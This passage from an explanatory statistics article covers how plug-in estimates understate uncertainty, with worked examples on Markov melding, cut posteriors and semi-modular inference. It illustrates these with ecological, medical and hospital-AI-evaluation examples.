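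Now suppose the assessor keeps the uncertainty. With a uniform prior, as for the tool, each component's success rate has a Beta(99, 3) posterior with a mean of 99/102, or 97.1%. If the three rates are independent, a Monte Carlo simulation like the one in the cyber-risk model gives a distribution for the whole assistant's failure rate. The mean is 8.6%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below about 13.4%. The probability that it exceeds the 10% limit is about 28%.

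The rise from 5.9% to 8.6% comes from the uniform prior, which affects each component's average as if the tests had produced one more pass and one more failure. With only two observed failures, a third makes a big difference. An assessor who multiplied the three posterior mean pass rates would also get a failure rate of 8.6%. The product is linear in each rate when the other two are fixed, so if the rates are independent, its mean equals the product of their means. That would not hold if all three components shared a single unknown failure rate. Propagating the uncertainty adds the spread, which has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Without it, the assessor has no basis for the 13.4% or the 28%.

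The 28% also depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior is pessimistic about a component that engineers have reason to think works, because it gives a 50% pass rate the same initial weight as a 99% one. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, which lowers the mean failure rate to 7.2% and the probability of exceeding the limit to about 14%. A still more optimistic prior, which keeps each component's mean pass rate at exactly 98%, gives an overall mean failure rate of 5.9% and a probability of about 5%. The assessor has to defend the choice of prior because the data contain so few failures. But all three priors give a nonzero probability of exceeding the limit, while treating 5.9% as exact gives zero.

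Measuring one component more precisely reduces the end-to-end uncertainty only modestly, because each component contributes about a third of the variance. Testing the transcriber 10,000 times instead of 100, with the same 98% pass rate, would lower the standard deviation of the end-to-end estimate from 2.7 to about 2.2 percentage points.

How much the missing term matters also depends on how many consultations the claim covers. Suppose the hospital wants to forecast failures in the next 1,000 consultations, each with the same, independent chance of failing. An assessor who plugs in 8.6% expects 86 failures with a standard deviation of about 9. In the law of total variance, the first term is about 78 and the second is about 738, so the total is 816 and the correct standard deviation is about 29. The plug-in forecast leaves out roughly 90% of the variance.

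Treating the estimate as known leaves out about a third of the uncertainty over the next 50 consultations but none for a single one, where the probability of failure is 8.6% whether or not the estimate is treated as known. Chance variation tends to cancel out over many consultations, but an error in the estimated rate affects all of them. Using a single value therefore does little harm in a decision about one patient and much more in a claim about a year of use.

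### How statisticians corrected for it

Economists met this problem when they needed data that nobody had collected. For example, a researcher studying how workers' expectations of inflation affect their wage demands might have no survey of those expectations. The researcher could predict them with one regression and use the predictions in a second as if they were observed. Such predictions are called generated regressors, and Adrian Pagan analysed their effects in 1984.

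A year later, Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, showed that hypothesis tests based on the uncorrected second step are biased even in large samples. The diamond example suggests why. As data accumulate, *s*₁ and *s*₂ both shrink, but if they shrink at the same rate, their ratio and the coverage stay the same. Murphy and Topel gave a general method for calculating correct standard errors, which works even when estimating both models together is impractical. The correction had a major effect on the tests in two examples from the economics literature of the time. *Calculating Murphy–Topel variance estimates in Stata* (2006), a guide for users of the statistical program Stata, explains that the two-step estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as the data grow, but the reported uncertainty needs adjusting.

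Bayesian statisticians faced a version of this problem. In a hierarchical model, each unknown has a prior, and that prior may depend on further unknowns. For example, an analyst might assume that the assistant's failure rates at 20 hospitals vary around some overall average. *The empirical Bayes approach*, a textbook chapter, explains that empirical Bayes methods estimate the last layer of unknowns from the data and then treat the prior as known. The analyst would estimate the overall average from the 20 hospitals and treat it as exact when calculating each hospital's rate. In 1989, Robert Kass and Duane Steffey published approximations that add back the variance from estimating that last layer.

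Donald Rubin's work on missing data gives the two terms of the law their plainest form. If some people in a survey didn't state their income, an analyst could fill each gap with a best guess and carry on, but the results would look too certain. Rubin's method, multiple imputation, fills the gaps several times with different plausible values and analyses each completed data set separately. The average of the variances from these analyses is the within-imputation variance, *Ū*, and the variance among their estimates is the between-imputation variance, *B*. With *m* completed data sets, the total is

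*T* = *Ū* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B*

The 1/*m* term accounts for the limited number of imputations. *Why and when multiple imputation works*, from a textbook on missing data, gives an example with 25 people and ten imputations that relates body mass index to age. For the effect of age, *Ū* is 0.906 and *B* is 0.238, so *T* is about 1.17. The missing data account for 22% of the total variance. When this share is above 50%, how an analyst fills the gaps affects the final result more than the main analysis does. In the forecast for 1,000 consultations, the corresponding share was about 90%, so uncertainty about the component scores matters far more than chance variation between consultations.

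Despite these corrections, plug-in analysis is still common. *Chained Markov melding using divide and conquer sequential Monte Carlo* (Liu and Goudie, 2026) calls it pervasive in work that combines several sources of data. Researchers use it largely because fitting all the models together takes a lot of computing.

### Multiplying point values for alien life

In longer chains, treating estimates as known can hide much more than a few percentage points. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that the universe is full of intelligent life and the absence of any sign of it. The expectation often comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors. These include the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation stays detectable.

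Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from multiplying point values for factors that nobody knows well. Their simplest example is an imaginary galaxy of 100 billion stars, where the chance that intelligent life arises at any one star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilisations, and a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ that the galaxy has no intelligent life. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21.45% of the time.

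The factors are independent, so the mean is 100 civilisations in both versions, just as the mean for the hospital assistant was the same whether or not the assessor propagated the uncertainty. But the median in the second version is only about 9, far below the mean, because a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls the mean up. If several factors are near zero, the galaxy will probably be empty. An analyst who checked only the mean would miss how likely an empty galaxy is.

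Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges based on the scientific literature to estimate the number of civilisations in the Milky Way. Their mean was 27 million, but their median was 0.32. They estimated a 52% probability that the expected number is below one and a 38% probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

These probabilities depend on the ranges, much as the hospital's 28% depends on its prior. The factor for how often life begins has by far the widest range, extending to extremely small values, and there is little evidence about how small it could be. Because this factor is a probability and can't exceed 1, widening its range on a logarithmic scale mostly adds very low values, which makes it more likely that we are alone. If its range is similar to those of the other factors, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe falls to almost zero, while the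 probability that we are alone in the Milky Way stays close to one half.

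## How does Markov melding join separate models, and what did it show?

An analyst who wants to keep all the uncertainty can join the separate models into one and fit it to all the data. This is difficult when different people built the models, because they may have made different assumptions about the same unknown. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (Goudie, Presanis and colleagues, 2018) introduced a general method for joining such models.

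Each source of data has a submodel, which contains the data *Y*ₘ, unknowns *ψ*ₘ that appear in no other submodel, and a quantity *φ* shared with other submodels. In the curator's problem, one submodel describes the measurement of the case, and the other describes the scale reading for the case and diamond together. Both contain the weight of the case, which is *φ*, and only the second contains the diamond's weight.

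A submodel has to be a complete probability model. It gives a joint probability, *p*ₘ(*φ*, *ψ*ₘ, *Y*ₘ), for every combination of unknowns and data, so it includes a prior, *p*ₘ(*φ*), for the shared quantity.

### Joining submodels that have the same prior

If all *M* submodels have the same prior *p*(*φ*), the analyst can join them in a Markov combination, which Dawid and Lauritzen defined in 1993:

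joint model = *p*(*φ*) × *p*₁(*ψ*₁, *Y*₁ | *φ*) × … × *p*_M(*ψ*_M, *Y*_M | *φ*)

The prior appears once. Each of the other factors describes one submodel's own unknowns and data for a given value of *φ*. Multiplying the complete submodels together would count the prior *M* times.

The formula assumes conditional independence, which means that once *φ* is known, the data and unknowns in one submodel carry no further information about those in another. A faulty scale used for both of the curator's measurements would break this assumption, because its error would affect both readings even if the curator knew the case's true weight.

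Suppose the museum's catalogue also gives the diamond's weight as 4.0 grams, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The curator then has two estimates, 4.0 grams from the catalogue and 5.0 grams from subtracting the case's weight from the scale reading. Both have a variance of 0.25, so the joint analysis takes their simple average, 4.50 grams, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

A plug-in analysis uses a variance of only 0.16 for the 5.0 estimate, so it gives that estimate too much weight and arrives at 4.61 grams with a standard deviation of 0.31. The result is too certain and is shifted towards 5.0, even though every relation in the problem is linear. When an analyst averages several pieces of evidence, understating the uncertainty of one pulls the average towards it.

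The joint analysis also raises the estimate for the case from 200.0 to 200.2 grams, because the catalogue suggests the diamond accounts for less of the total. In a plug-in analysis, later data cannot change an earlier estimate.

### Joining submodels whose priors differ

Separately built submodels seldom have identical priors. Goudie and colleagues solve this with marginal replacement, which divides each submodel by its own prior for *φ* and multiplies it by a common one, called the pooled prior. Of all the ways to give a submodel the new prior, this one changes it least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Combining the altered submodels gives the melded model:

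melded model = *p*_pool(*φ*) × [*p*₁(*φ*, *ψ*₁, *Y*₁) / *p*₁(*φ*)] × … × [*p*_M(*φ*, *ψ*_M, *Y*_M) / *p*_M(*φ*)]

The factor at the front is the agreed prior for the shared quantity, *φ*. Each bracket contains one submodel with its original prior for *φ* removed. Removing that prior doesn't change the submodel's distribution for its own unknowns and data, given *φ*.

The analyst has to choose how to pool the priors. Suppose a supplier's prior for the transcriber's failure rate is Beta(2, 98), with a mean of 2%, and the hospital's is Beta(10, 90), with a mean of 10%. The pooling rules that Goudie and colleagues describe give quite different results, shown here with each prior weighted one half in linear and logarithmic pooling.

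| Pooling rule | What it does | Mean failure rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Takes a weighted average of the priors | 6.0% | 4.6 |
| Logarithmic | Raises each prior to the power of its weight, then multiplies | 6.0% | 2.4 |
| Product of experts | Multiplies the priors, each at full weight | 5.6% | 1.6 |
| Dictatorial | Uses one prior and ignores the other | 2.0% or 10.0% | 1.4 or 3.0 |

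Linear pooling produces a distribution with two peaks, one near each original prior. Product-of-experts pooling produces a narrow peak between them. This rule is the easiest to compute because the pooled prior cancels the priors in the denominators, but it treats the two priors as separate evidence. If the supplier and the hospital had both based their priors on the same published trial, it would count the trial twice, so melding can itself produce overconfidence.

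The choice of pooling rule matters less when data are plentiful. In one application, Goudie and colleagues estimated how many people were admitted to intensive care in England with pandemic influenza in the winter of 2010–11. One submodel's prior for that number was extremely flat, while the other's was concentrated in a small range. For adults, the pooling rule made little difference because the hospital data outweighed the prior. For children, the weights used in logarithmic pooling affected the upper end of the estimate.

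Goudie and colleagues warn that melding may give misleading results if the priors, submodels or data strongly conflict, and that analysts should investigate the conflict before joining the models. The supplier and the hospital in the example would do better to find out why one expects five times as many failures as the other before pooling their estimates.

### Chains of submodels

The original method requires one quantity that all the submodels share. Manderson and Goudie (2022), in *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding*, extended it to chains, in which only neighbours share something. In a chain of three, submodels 1 and 2 share *φ*₁₂, submodels 2 and 3 share *φ*₂₃, and nothing appears in all three. The melded model becomes

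*p*_pool(*φ*₁₂, *φ*₂₃) × [*p*₁(*φ*₁₂, *ψ*₁, *Y*₁) / *p*₁(*φ*₁₂)] × [*p*₂(*φ*₁₂, *φ*₂₃, *ψ*₂, *Y*₂) / *p*₂(*φ*₁₂, *φ*₂₃)] × [*p*₃(*φ*₂₃, *ψ*₃, *Y*₃) / *p*₃(*φ*₂₃)]

The factors have the same roles as before, but the pooled prior now covers two quantities. Submodel 2 contains both, and its prior may link them, for example by making high values of one more likely when the other is high. Manderson and Goudie's version of linear pooling discards any such link, while logarithmic pooling keeps some of it. In their illustration, the two quantities have a correlation of 0.8 in submodel 2's prior. If that submodel gets half the total weight in logarithmic pooling, the correlation in the pooled prior is about 0.68.

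### Fitting the joined model in stages

Manderson and Goudie's sampler works in two stages to avoid fitting the whole model at once. In stage one, the analyst fits submodels 1 and 3 separately, possibly on different computers, using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC is a standard technique that generates a long series of values, called draws, in which each value appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The analyst saves thousands of these draws.

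Stage two brings in submodel 2 and repeats three steps many times:

1. Pick a saved draw of *φ*₁₂ at random as a possible replacement for the current value. Accept it or keep the current value, depending on how well each fits submodel 2.
2. Do the same for *φ*₂₃.
3. Update *ψ*₂, the unknowns that belong only to submodel 2, with an ordinary MCMC step.

With product-of-experts pooling, the probability of accepting a new value *φ*′₁₂ in step 1 is the smaller of 1 and

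*p*₂(*φ*′₁₂, *φ*₂₃, *ψ*₂, *Y*₂) / *p*₂(*φ*₁₂, *φ*₂₃, *ψ*₂, *Y*₂)

Submodel 1 does not appear in this ratio because the saved draws already reflect its data. Values that fit those data well occur more often among the draws. Stage two can therefore run without the software or data behind submodels 1 and 3.

Goudie and colleagues had used a similar sampler to combine two kinds of data on British lapwings, records of ringed birds and a census. The two stages took 13.5 hours, compared with 22 hours for a standard analysis, although the runs differed in length. The ringing data alone suggested that frosty winters reduced adult survival considerably, but adding the census made the effect look weaker. The two-stage sampler reproduced this change, which a plug-in analysis would have missed.

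Stage two can only choose among values saved in stage one. If the later data support values that stage one rarely or never produced, the sampler has few or none of them to choose from. Manderson and Goudie also built their sampler for three submodels and expected it to perform poorly with many more.

Liu and Goudie use divide-and-conquer sequential Monte Carlo for longer chains. The method represents each posterior by a large set of weighted possible values, called particles. For a chain of 11 submodels, it first fits the six odd-numbered ones in parallel, which is possible because no two are neighbours. It then adds submodels 2 and 10, then 4 and 8, and finally 6, so the whole chain takes four stages.

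To add a submodel, the algorithm first pairs particles from the submodel's two neighbours. It then introduces the new submodel's data gradually, by raising their likelihood to a power that increases from 0 to 1. After each increase, it updates the weights, duplicates particles that fit well, drops those that fit badly, and adjusts the new submodel's own unknowns with a few MCMC steps. The gradual approach helps when the new data favour values that were uncommon before.

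Liu and Goudie tested this on 500 simulated datasets from a chain of 11 submodels, so they knew the true values. For the quantity that submodels 1 and 2 share, the extra data from joining the chain cut the average width of the 90% interval from 0.238 to 0.154. Coverage was 89.0% before joining and 91.6% after, so the narrower interval was not overconfident.

The results were worse for the quantity that submodels 5 and 6 share, which controls how quickly a hidden time series fluctuates. The nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only 83.6% of the time, both with the new sampler and with standard MCMC on the full model. When Liu and Goudie used a more specialised algorithm for submodel 6, coverage rose to 99.2% and the intervals became narrower. The priors were the same, so the shortfall probably came mostly from the computation. Even an analysis that carries all the uncertainty forward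 can be overconfident if the algorithm samples the possible values poorly.

Poor early samples can also limit the final result, because later stages can reweight the first-stage particles but cannot replace them with better ones. For the quantity that submodels 8 and 9 share, joining barely reduced the average squared error, from 2.69 to 2.63, whereas standard MCMC achieved 1.19. The simulation did not include a plug-in analysis, so it does not measure how much less accurate the results would have been with single values.

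### Little owls

The owl study shows that a summary can lose little information under good conditions. Manderson and Goudie used 25 years of data on a population of little owls. One submodel estimates survival from tagged owls that researchers later recaptured. Another uses nest records to estimate how many chicks each breeding female raises. A third submodel, between these two in the chain, describes the yearly number of occupied nest sites, which depends on survival, reproduction and immigration. Nobody counted the immigrants, so the model estimates their number from the population growth that survival and reproduction don't explain.

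The nest-site counts alone contain very little information about survival or reproduction, so the chain depends on its outer submodels. Ecologists had already built a joint model for these data, and it is a reliable benchmark because logarithmic pooling with all weights set to one half reproduces it exactly. Any difference between the melded and joint results must therefore come from the sampler. The results were nearly identical, and changing the pooling rule made little difference.

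Manderson and Goudie then replaced the posteriors from the outer submodels with normal distributions, passing on only their means, variances and correlations. This again nearly reproduced the joint analysis. Goudie and colleagues had shown earlier that this common shortcut approximates melding with product-of-experts pooling, and it works well when the posteriors are close to normal.

When Liu and Goudie later plugged in single values for survival and reproduction, they understated the uncertainty about immigration only slightly. The second term in the law of total variance, which this leaves out, must have been small compared with the uncertainty already in the nest-site counts.

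### Thirty-seven intensive-care patients

Plugging in estimates had a much larger effect in Manderson and Goudie's other study. They used records of 37 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-III database to investigate whether the rate at which patients receive fluid affects when their lungs begin to fail.

Doctors can define respiratory failure as a ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen below 300 mmHg. Staff usually measure this ratio only a few times a day, and it varies a lot, so the exact time of failure is uncertain. One submodel fits a smooth curve to each patient's measurements and calculates when the curve first crosses 300. If it never does, the patient counts as having left intensive care or died without respiratory failure. Another submodel fits two connected straight lines to each patient's running total of fluid, allowing for one change in treatment.

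The middle submodel connects the two. It describes the hazard, which is the rate at which patients who have not yet had respiratory failure develop it at time *t*:

*h*(*t*) = *γt*ᵞ⁻¹ × exp(*b* + *αr*(*t*))

Here *γ* determines whether the hazard rises or falls over time, *b* reflects the patient's age, sex and early blood tests, and *r*(*t*) is the rate of fluid gain in litres a day. The study's main parameter of interest is *α*. Each extra litre a day multiplies the hazard by *e* to the power *α*.

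Standard survival software needs one definite event time for each patient, so analysts usually plug in a point estimate. For comparison, Manderson and Goudie ran a plug-in analysis that fixed each patient's event time at its median and each fluid trajectory at its mean. The posterior for *α* was noticeably narrower than in the melded analysis and shifted towards higher values. The estimated effects of the patients' initial characteristics changed much less.

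These differences added up in the predictions. Manderson and Goudie calculated the average probability of remaining free of respiratory failure over time, with a 95% band for each analysis. The two bands overlapped only at early times, so at later times the analyses had almost no plausible values in common.

To find the cause, they fixed one quantity at a time. Fixing the event times caused most of the change in *α*, while fixing the fluid trajectories mattered much less. The fluid data had little noise, so the posterior for the trajectories was narrow. The event times were very uncertain, and for some patients the posterior had several peaks. One patient, for example, might have had respiratory failure partway through the stay or not at all.

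A median represents such a patient badly. Suppose ten patients each have a 60% chance of having had respiratory failure. Using each patient's median gives ten failures, when the expected number is six. The error is in the same direction for all ten, so it doesn't cancel out. Manderson and Goudie suspect that the multiple peaks caused the shift in *α* and that the width of the distributions caused the loss of uncertainty. An assessor who converts each uncertain component result into a pass or a fail before combining the results could make the same error.

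Manderson and Goudie conclude that the plug-in result is overconfident and biased. This is well supported if "biased" means different from an analysis that keeps more of the uncertainty. Bias relative to the true value of *α* can't be checked, because nobody knows that value for these patients. The study is also small, and it included only patients with at least 12 oxygen measurements, the first six of them above 350, who may not be typical. Its main results appear as plots without exact figures, so it is hard to say how much narrower the plug-in interval was.

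The middle submodel's formula lets the hazard rise or fall over time only in a simple way, and Manderson and Goudie found it too inflexible for these data. The melded result may therefore also be wrong, and some of the gap between the two analyses could come from how each responds to the poor formula.

Even the melded analysis contains a plug-in step. About 20% of the blood samples had no label showing whether they came from an artery or a vein, and only arterial samples were suitable. The database's maintainers had used a regression to predict the missing labels, and Manderson and Goudie treated these predictions as correct. They note that another submodel could in theory carry forward the uncertainty in these labels.

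### From owls to AI components

A hospital assistant can have the same structure as the owl model. Suppose its transcriber and order-entry tool have each passed 98 of 100 tests, but nobody has tested its drafting model separately. The assistant produces the right orders in 800 of 1,000 pilot consultations. The two sets of component tests are the outer submodels, and the pilot is the middle one. The shared quantities are the success rates of the transcriber and the order-entry tool. The drafting model's success rate corresponds to owl immigration, because the analyst has to infer it from the pilot failures that the other two rates don't explain.

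With uniform priors, the two tested components have mean success rates of 97.1% each, so together they succeed about 94.2% of the time. The drafting model's success rate is therefore about 0.80 / 0.942, or 85%. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 1.3 percentage points if the two tested rates are treated as exact, but about 2.5 if their uncertainty is included. Treating the rates as exact would produce a nominal 95% interval that contains the true rate only a little over 70% of the time. The pilot measures this assistant's overall failure rate directly, so understating the uncertainty does the most harm if the hospital reuses the drafting estimate in a safety claim about another assistant.

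Melding links submodels through an unknown rate they share, not through the text that one component sends to the next. Three components can form a pipeline even if their test reports have no quantity in common. Without a pilot or other data on how the components work together, melding has nothing to reconcile, and a simple Monte Carlo simulation like the earlier one is enough.

Working in stages could also suit a supply chain. Liu and Goudie point out that hospitals often cannot pool patient data for privacy reasons, but a staged analysis can still combine their findings. Similarly, a transcriber's supplier could send draws from its posterior to the hospital without revealing its test recordings.

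The analogy is weaker in other respects. Published applications of Markov melding are mainly in ecology and infectious disease, where researchers routinely build full probability models. AI component evaluations rarely include such models. Murray and colleagues, for example, had only an overall score for Cybench. When a supplier reports passes and failures, an assessor can build a simple submodel by adding a prior and assuming that tests fail independently and with the same probability. This is harder with scores like those in the medical-order competition, which are not shares of consultations handled correctly.

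Many AI systems are more complicated than chains. A drafting model might consult several tools, send its work back for correction, or be built on the same language model as its checker. Liu and Goudie say that melding still needs to be extended to more complicated networks, such as one in which three submodels share one quantity and two of them also share another.

Melding also takes the structure of the middle submodel as given. In the pilot example, the analysis assumes that orders go wrong only when one of the three components fails, and the components fail independently. If some orders went wrong because the order-entry tool misread a date format that the drafting model had used correctly, the analysis would wrongly attribute most of those errors to the drafting model, the only component without its own test results.

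## What if one component's model is wrong?

In a joint analysis, every submodel influences the estimates of the shared quantities, so one bad submodel can spoil estimates that were good on their own. Statisticians call a submodel misspecified if no values of its unknowns would reproduce the process that generated the data. Feedback is their term for the influence of later data on an earlier estimate. Feedback was useful when the museum's catalogue raised the curator's estimate for the case, but it does harm when the later submodel is misspecified.

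### A contaminated benchmark

Suppose a hospital's transcriber correctly transcribes 360 of the hospital's 400 test recordings, or 90%. The uncertainty in that figure has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The supplier reports 98% on a public benchmark of 10,000 recordings. The analyst suspects that the benchmark is slightly easier than real consultations, so in the benchmark's submodel the expected score is the transcriber's true accuracy plus an unknown inflation. The prior for the inflation is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. In fact the benchmark is contaminated, meaning many of its recordings were in the transcriber's training data, and the inflation is about 8 points.

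With 10,000 recordings, chance error in the benchmark score is tiny, and the submodel allows for little inflation. The joint analysis therefore gives the benchmark about twice the weight of the hospital's own tests. It estimates the accuracy at 95.5%, with a 95% interval from 93.9% to 97.1%. The hospital's tests alone give an interval from 87.1% to 92.9%. Adding the benchmark narrows the interval and moves it away from the true accuracy.

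The prior for the inflation is at fault. If its standard deviation were 10 points instead of 1, the joint estimate would be 90.2%. Correcting the submodel is the better remedy when the analyst knows what is wrong with it, but often the analyst only suspects a problem.

*Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models* (Bayarri, Berger and Liu, 2009) examines several cases in which Bayes' theorem gives suspect information too much influence over other sources. One case combines a small unbiased dataset with a large biased one, as in the transcriber example. Drug researchers had already met this problem. They generally understand how a drug moves through the body better than they understand its effects, so some estimated the movement separately to keep a doubtful model of the effects from distorting that estimate.

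### Joint, cut and plug-in analyses

Let *φ* be the transcriber's accuracy and *ψ* the benchmark's inflation. *Y*₁ is the hospital's test data and *Y*₂ the benchmark data. The joint analysis estimates *φ* from both:

*p*(*φ* | *Y*₁, *Y*₂) ∝ *p*(*φ* | *Y*₁) × *p*(*Y*₂ | *φ*)

The last factor is the feedback. It measures how well each value of *φ* predicts the benchmark data, averaged over the prior for *ψ*:

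*p*(*Y*₂ | *φ*) = ∫ *p*(*Y*₂ | *φ*, *ψ*) *p*(*ψ* | *φ*) d*ψ*

The three analyses differ only in how they handle *φ*:

- Full posterior (joint analysis): *p*(*φ* | *Y*₁, *Y*₂) × *p*(*ψ* | *φ*, *Y*₂)
- Cut posterior: *p*(*φ* | *Y*₁) × *p*(*ψ* | *φ*, *Y*₂)
- Plug-in distribution: *φ* fixed at an estimate *φ̂*, with *p*(*ψ* | *φ̂*, *Y*₂)

The cut posterior drops the feedback but keeps the whole distribution of *φ* from the hospital's tests. Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, points out that it is a valid probability distribution but not a true posterior, because it ignores what *Y*₂ implies about *φ*. For the transcriber, the three analyses give these estimates and 95% intervals:

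| Analysis | Accuracy | Inflation of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 95.5% (93.9 to 97.1) | 2.4 points (0.8 to 4.1) |
| Cut | 90.0% (87.1 to 92.9) | 7.8 points (4.9 to 10.7) |
| Plug-in | 90.0%, with no interval | 7.8 points (7.6 to 8.1) |

Neither the cut nor the plug-in analysis lets the benchmark affect the accuracy estimate, but only the cut accounts for the equal and opposite error that a mistake in that estimate would cause in the estimated inflation. Suppose a rival transcriber scores 97% on the same benchmark, and the hospital assumes that this score is inflated by the same amount. The plug-in analysis puts the rival's true accuracy between 88.7% and 89.6%, while the cut puts it between 86.2% and 92.1%.

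Keeping evaluations separate therefore doesn't require passing on a single value. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) lists reasons for blocking feedback, including misspecification, heavy computation, and the convenience of developing modules separately. A cut posterior can meet all of these needs and still carry the uncertainty about *φ* forward.

### Thirteen countries and a virus

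Plummer's main example uses real data on human papillomavirus (HPV), some types of which cause cervical cancer. One submodel estimates the share of women with high-risk HPV in each of 13 countries from surveys. The other assumes that the logarithm of a country's cancer rate rises linearly with that share, and estimates the slope. The surveys are fairly reliable, but the linear relationship is speculative. In a joint analysis, the cancer data alter the estimated infection rates so that the countries fit the line better.

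The full and cut posteriors for the slope barely overlap. Plummer computed the cut posterior by multiple imputation, treating the infection rates as the missing data. About 98% of the variance in the slope came from differences between the imputations. A plug-in analysis would keep only the other 2% or so, so its standard deviation would be roughly a seventh of the correct size.

### Computing a cut posterior

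The "cut" function in the statistical program OpenBUGS is meant to sample from the cut posterior in a single run, but Plummer showed that it doesn't. When he ran the HPV example with three of the program's sampling methods, he got three different distributions for the slope. Each method's two parallel runs agreed with each other, so the usual convergence check would not have revealed the problem.

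At each step, the program draws new infection rates and then adjusts the slope, but the new slope still partly depends on the old one, which suited different infection rates. Plummer's modified algorithm, which is still approximate, moves from the old rates to the new ones gradually, updating the slope along the way. In the HPV example, the results stabilized at between 64 and 128 intermediate steps.

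Multiple imputation is simpler and works well on parallel computers, but it requires a separate fit for every draw. Hutchings and colleagues reduce the computation by fitting the second submodel at a few values of the shared quantity and training a statistical model to predict the results at others. The curator's problem needs only two fits, because the estimate for the diamond changes linearly with the assumed weight of the case.

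### Choosing by prediction

*Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing between joint and modular analyses by how well they predict data. An analysis's score is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to each observation before using that observation. The analyst first selects the distribution of the shared quantity that best predicts the trusted submodel's data, and then, among the analyses that keep this distribution, selects the one that best predicts the other data.

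Jacob and colleagues tested the procedure on a version of the biased-data problem with 100 good measurements, whose true mean was 0, and 1,000 measurements with a bias of 1. The prior assumed a bias of around 0.1. The joint analysis predicted the good measurements worse (−165.0) than the trusted submodel alone (−144.5), and worse than the prior with no data (−151.4). The procedure therefore chose the cut posterior, although the joint analysis predicted the biased data better. Jacob and colleagues accept this because the shared quantity in the joint analysis no longer represents the mean of the good measurements.

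The score is less useful for detecting overconfidence. The cut and plug-in analyses tied on the biased data, at −1443.4 each, but the averages that Jacob and colleagues report imply different 95% intervals for the bias, about 0.70 to 1.08 under the cut and 0.83 to 0.95 under the plug-in. The plug-in interval misses the true value of 1. Predictions of the biased data depend only on the sum of the mean and the bias, and errors in the two largely cancel out. In the HPV example, however, the cut predicted the cancer data much better than the plug-in.

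All four of the paper's examples come from earlier work that recommended modular methods, and modular analysis did better than joint analysis in each. The examples do not test whether the procedure would choose a joint analysis when it should.

### When a slightly wrong submodel still helps

Cutting feedback also discards useful information. If the benchmark's inflation were only 1 point, the joint estimate of the transcriber's accuracy would typically be off by about 0.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for the cut estimate. The joint estimate is more accurate on average until the inflation reaches about 2.1 points. At the actual inflation of 8 points, it is typically off by 5.5 points.

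Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, proved a general version of this trade-off. They considered misspecification that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of observations *n* grows, which makes it hard to detect clearly even in a large dataset. In large samples, the joint estimate has the smallest possible variance but an unknown bias, while the cut estimate of the shared quantity has no bias but a variance at least as large. If the joint estimate has any bias, only the cut posterior's intervals for the shared quantity have the correct coverage.

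The analysis that is more accurate on average can therefore have worse coverage. If the benchmark's inflation were 2 points, the joint estimate would be slightly more accurate than the cut estimate, but its nominal 95% interval would contain the true accuracy only about 71% of the time. An assessor who needs to show that a failure rate is below a limit should care more about coverage than about the slight gain in average accuracy.

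Semi-modular inference, which Carmona and Nicholls introduced in 2020, allows partial feedback. Frazier and Nott's version mixes the two distributions of the shared quantity:

*p*_ω(*φ*) = (1 − *ω*) × *p*(*φ* | *Y*₁) + *ω* × *p*(*φ* | *Y*₁, *Y*₂)

Setting *ω* to 0 gives the cut posterior, and setting it to 1 gives the full posterior. The weight is

*ω* = min(1, *γ*/*D*)

where *γ* is a constant that the analyst chooses and *D* is *n* times the squared distance between the cut and joint estimates. For a single quantity, Frazier and Nott use the reduction in variance from the joint analysis divided by the squared gap between the two estimates. In the transcriber example, *ω* is about 0.05, so the analysis nearly ignores the benchmark. If the benchmark score were 93%, *ω* would be about 0.37, and at 91% it would be 1.

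Their main theorem compares posterior risk, which is the expected loss when a draw from the posterior stands in for the true value. It holds in large samples under these conditions, along with some technical ones:

- The trusted submodel is correct, and the misspecification in the other is mild in the sense above.
- The loss function is smooth, as squared error is.
- tr(*ΥM*) ≥ 2‖*ΥM*‖. Here *M* is a matrix of the extra variance from cutting, *Υ* is the curvature of the loss function, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The double bars denote the matrix's norm, a measure of its size. The distance in *D* is also weighted by *Υ*.
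- *γ* is above 0 and at most 2(tr(*ΥM*) − 2‖*ΥM*‖).

The mixture's risk is then no higher than the cut posterior's, whatever the size of the bias. It is also no higher than the full posterior's if the joint analysis's squared bias exceeds the cut's by at least tr(*ΥM*).

The conditions on the trace and *γ* can both hold only if the submodels share at least three quantities, so the theorem does not cover the transcriber, whose accuracy is the only shared quantity. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In simulations with one shared quantity, the mixture usually beat the cut but could do slightly worse when contamination was heavy.

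Frazier and Nott also simulated 100 groups of measurements in which one group's average was far outside the model's expected range. A joint analysis partly accounts for such an outlier by overestimating the noise within that group. With five measurements per group, the joint analysis had more than 800 times the cut's risk when estimating that noise, and the mixture reverted to the cut. With 20 measurements per group and a milder outlier, the joint analysis did slightly better than the cut, and the mixture did better than both.

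The theorem does not guarantee correct coverage, and Frazier and Nott acknowledge that the mixture's intervals are not calibrated when *ω* is above 0. If a safety claim depends on an interval, a more accurate estimate may not be worth the loss of coverage.

### Deciding how much feedback to allow

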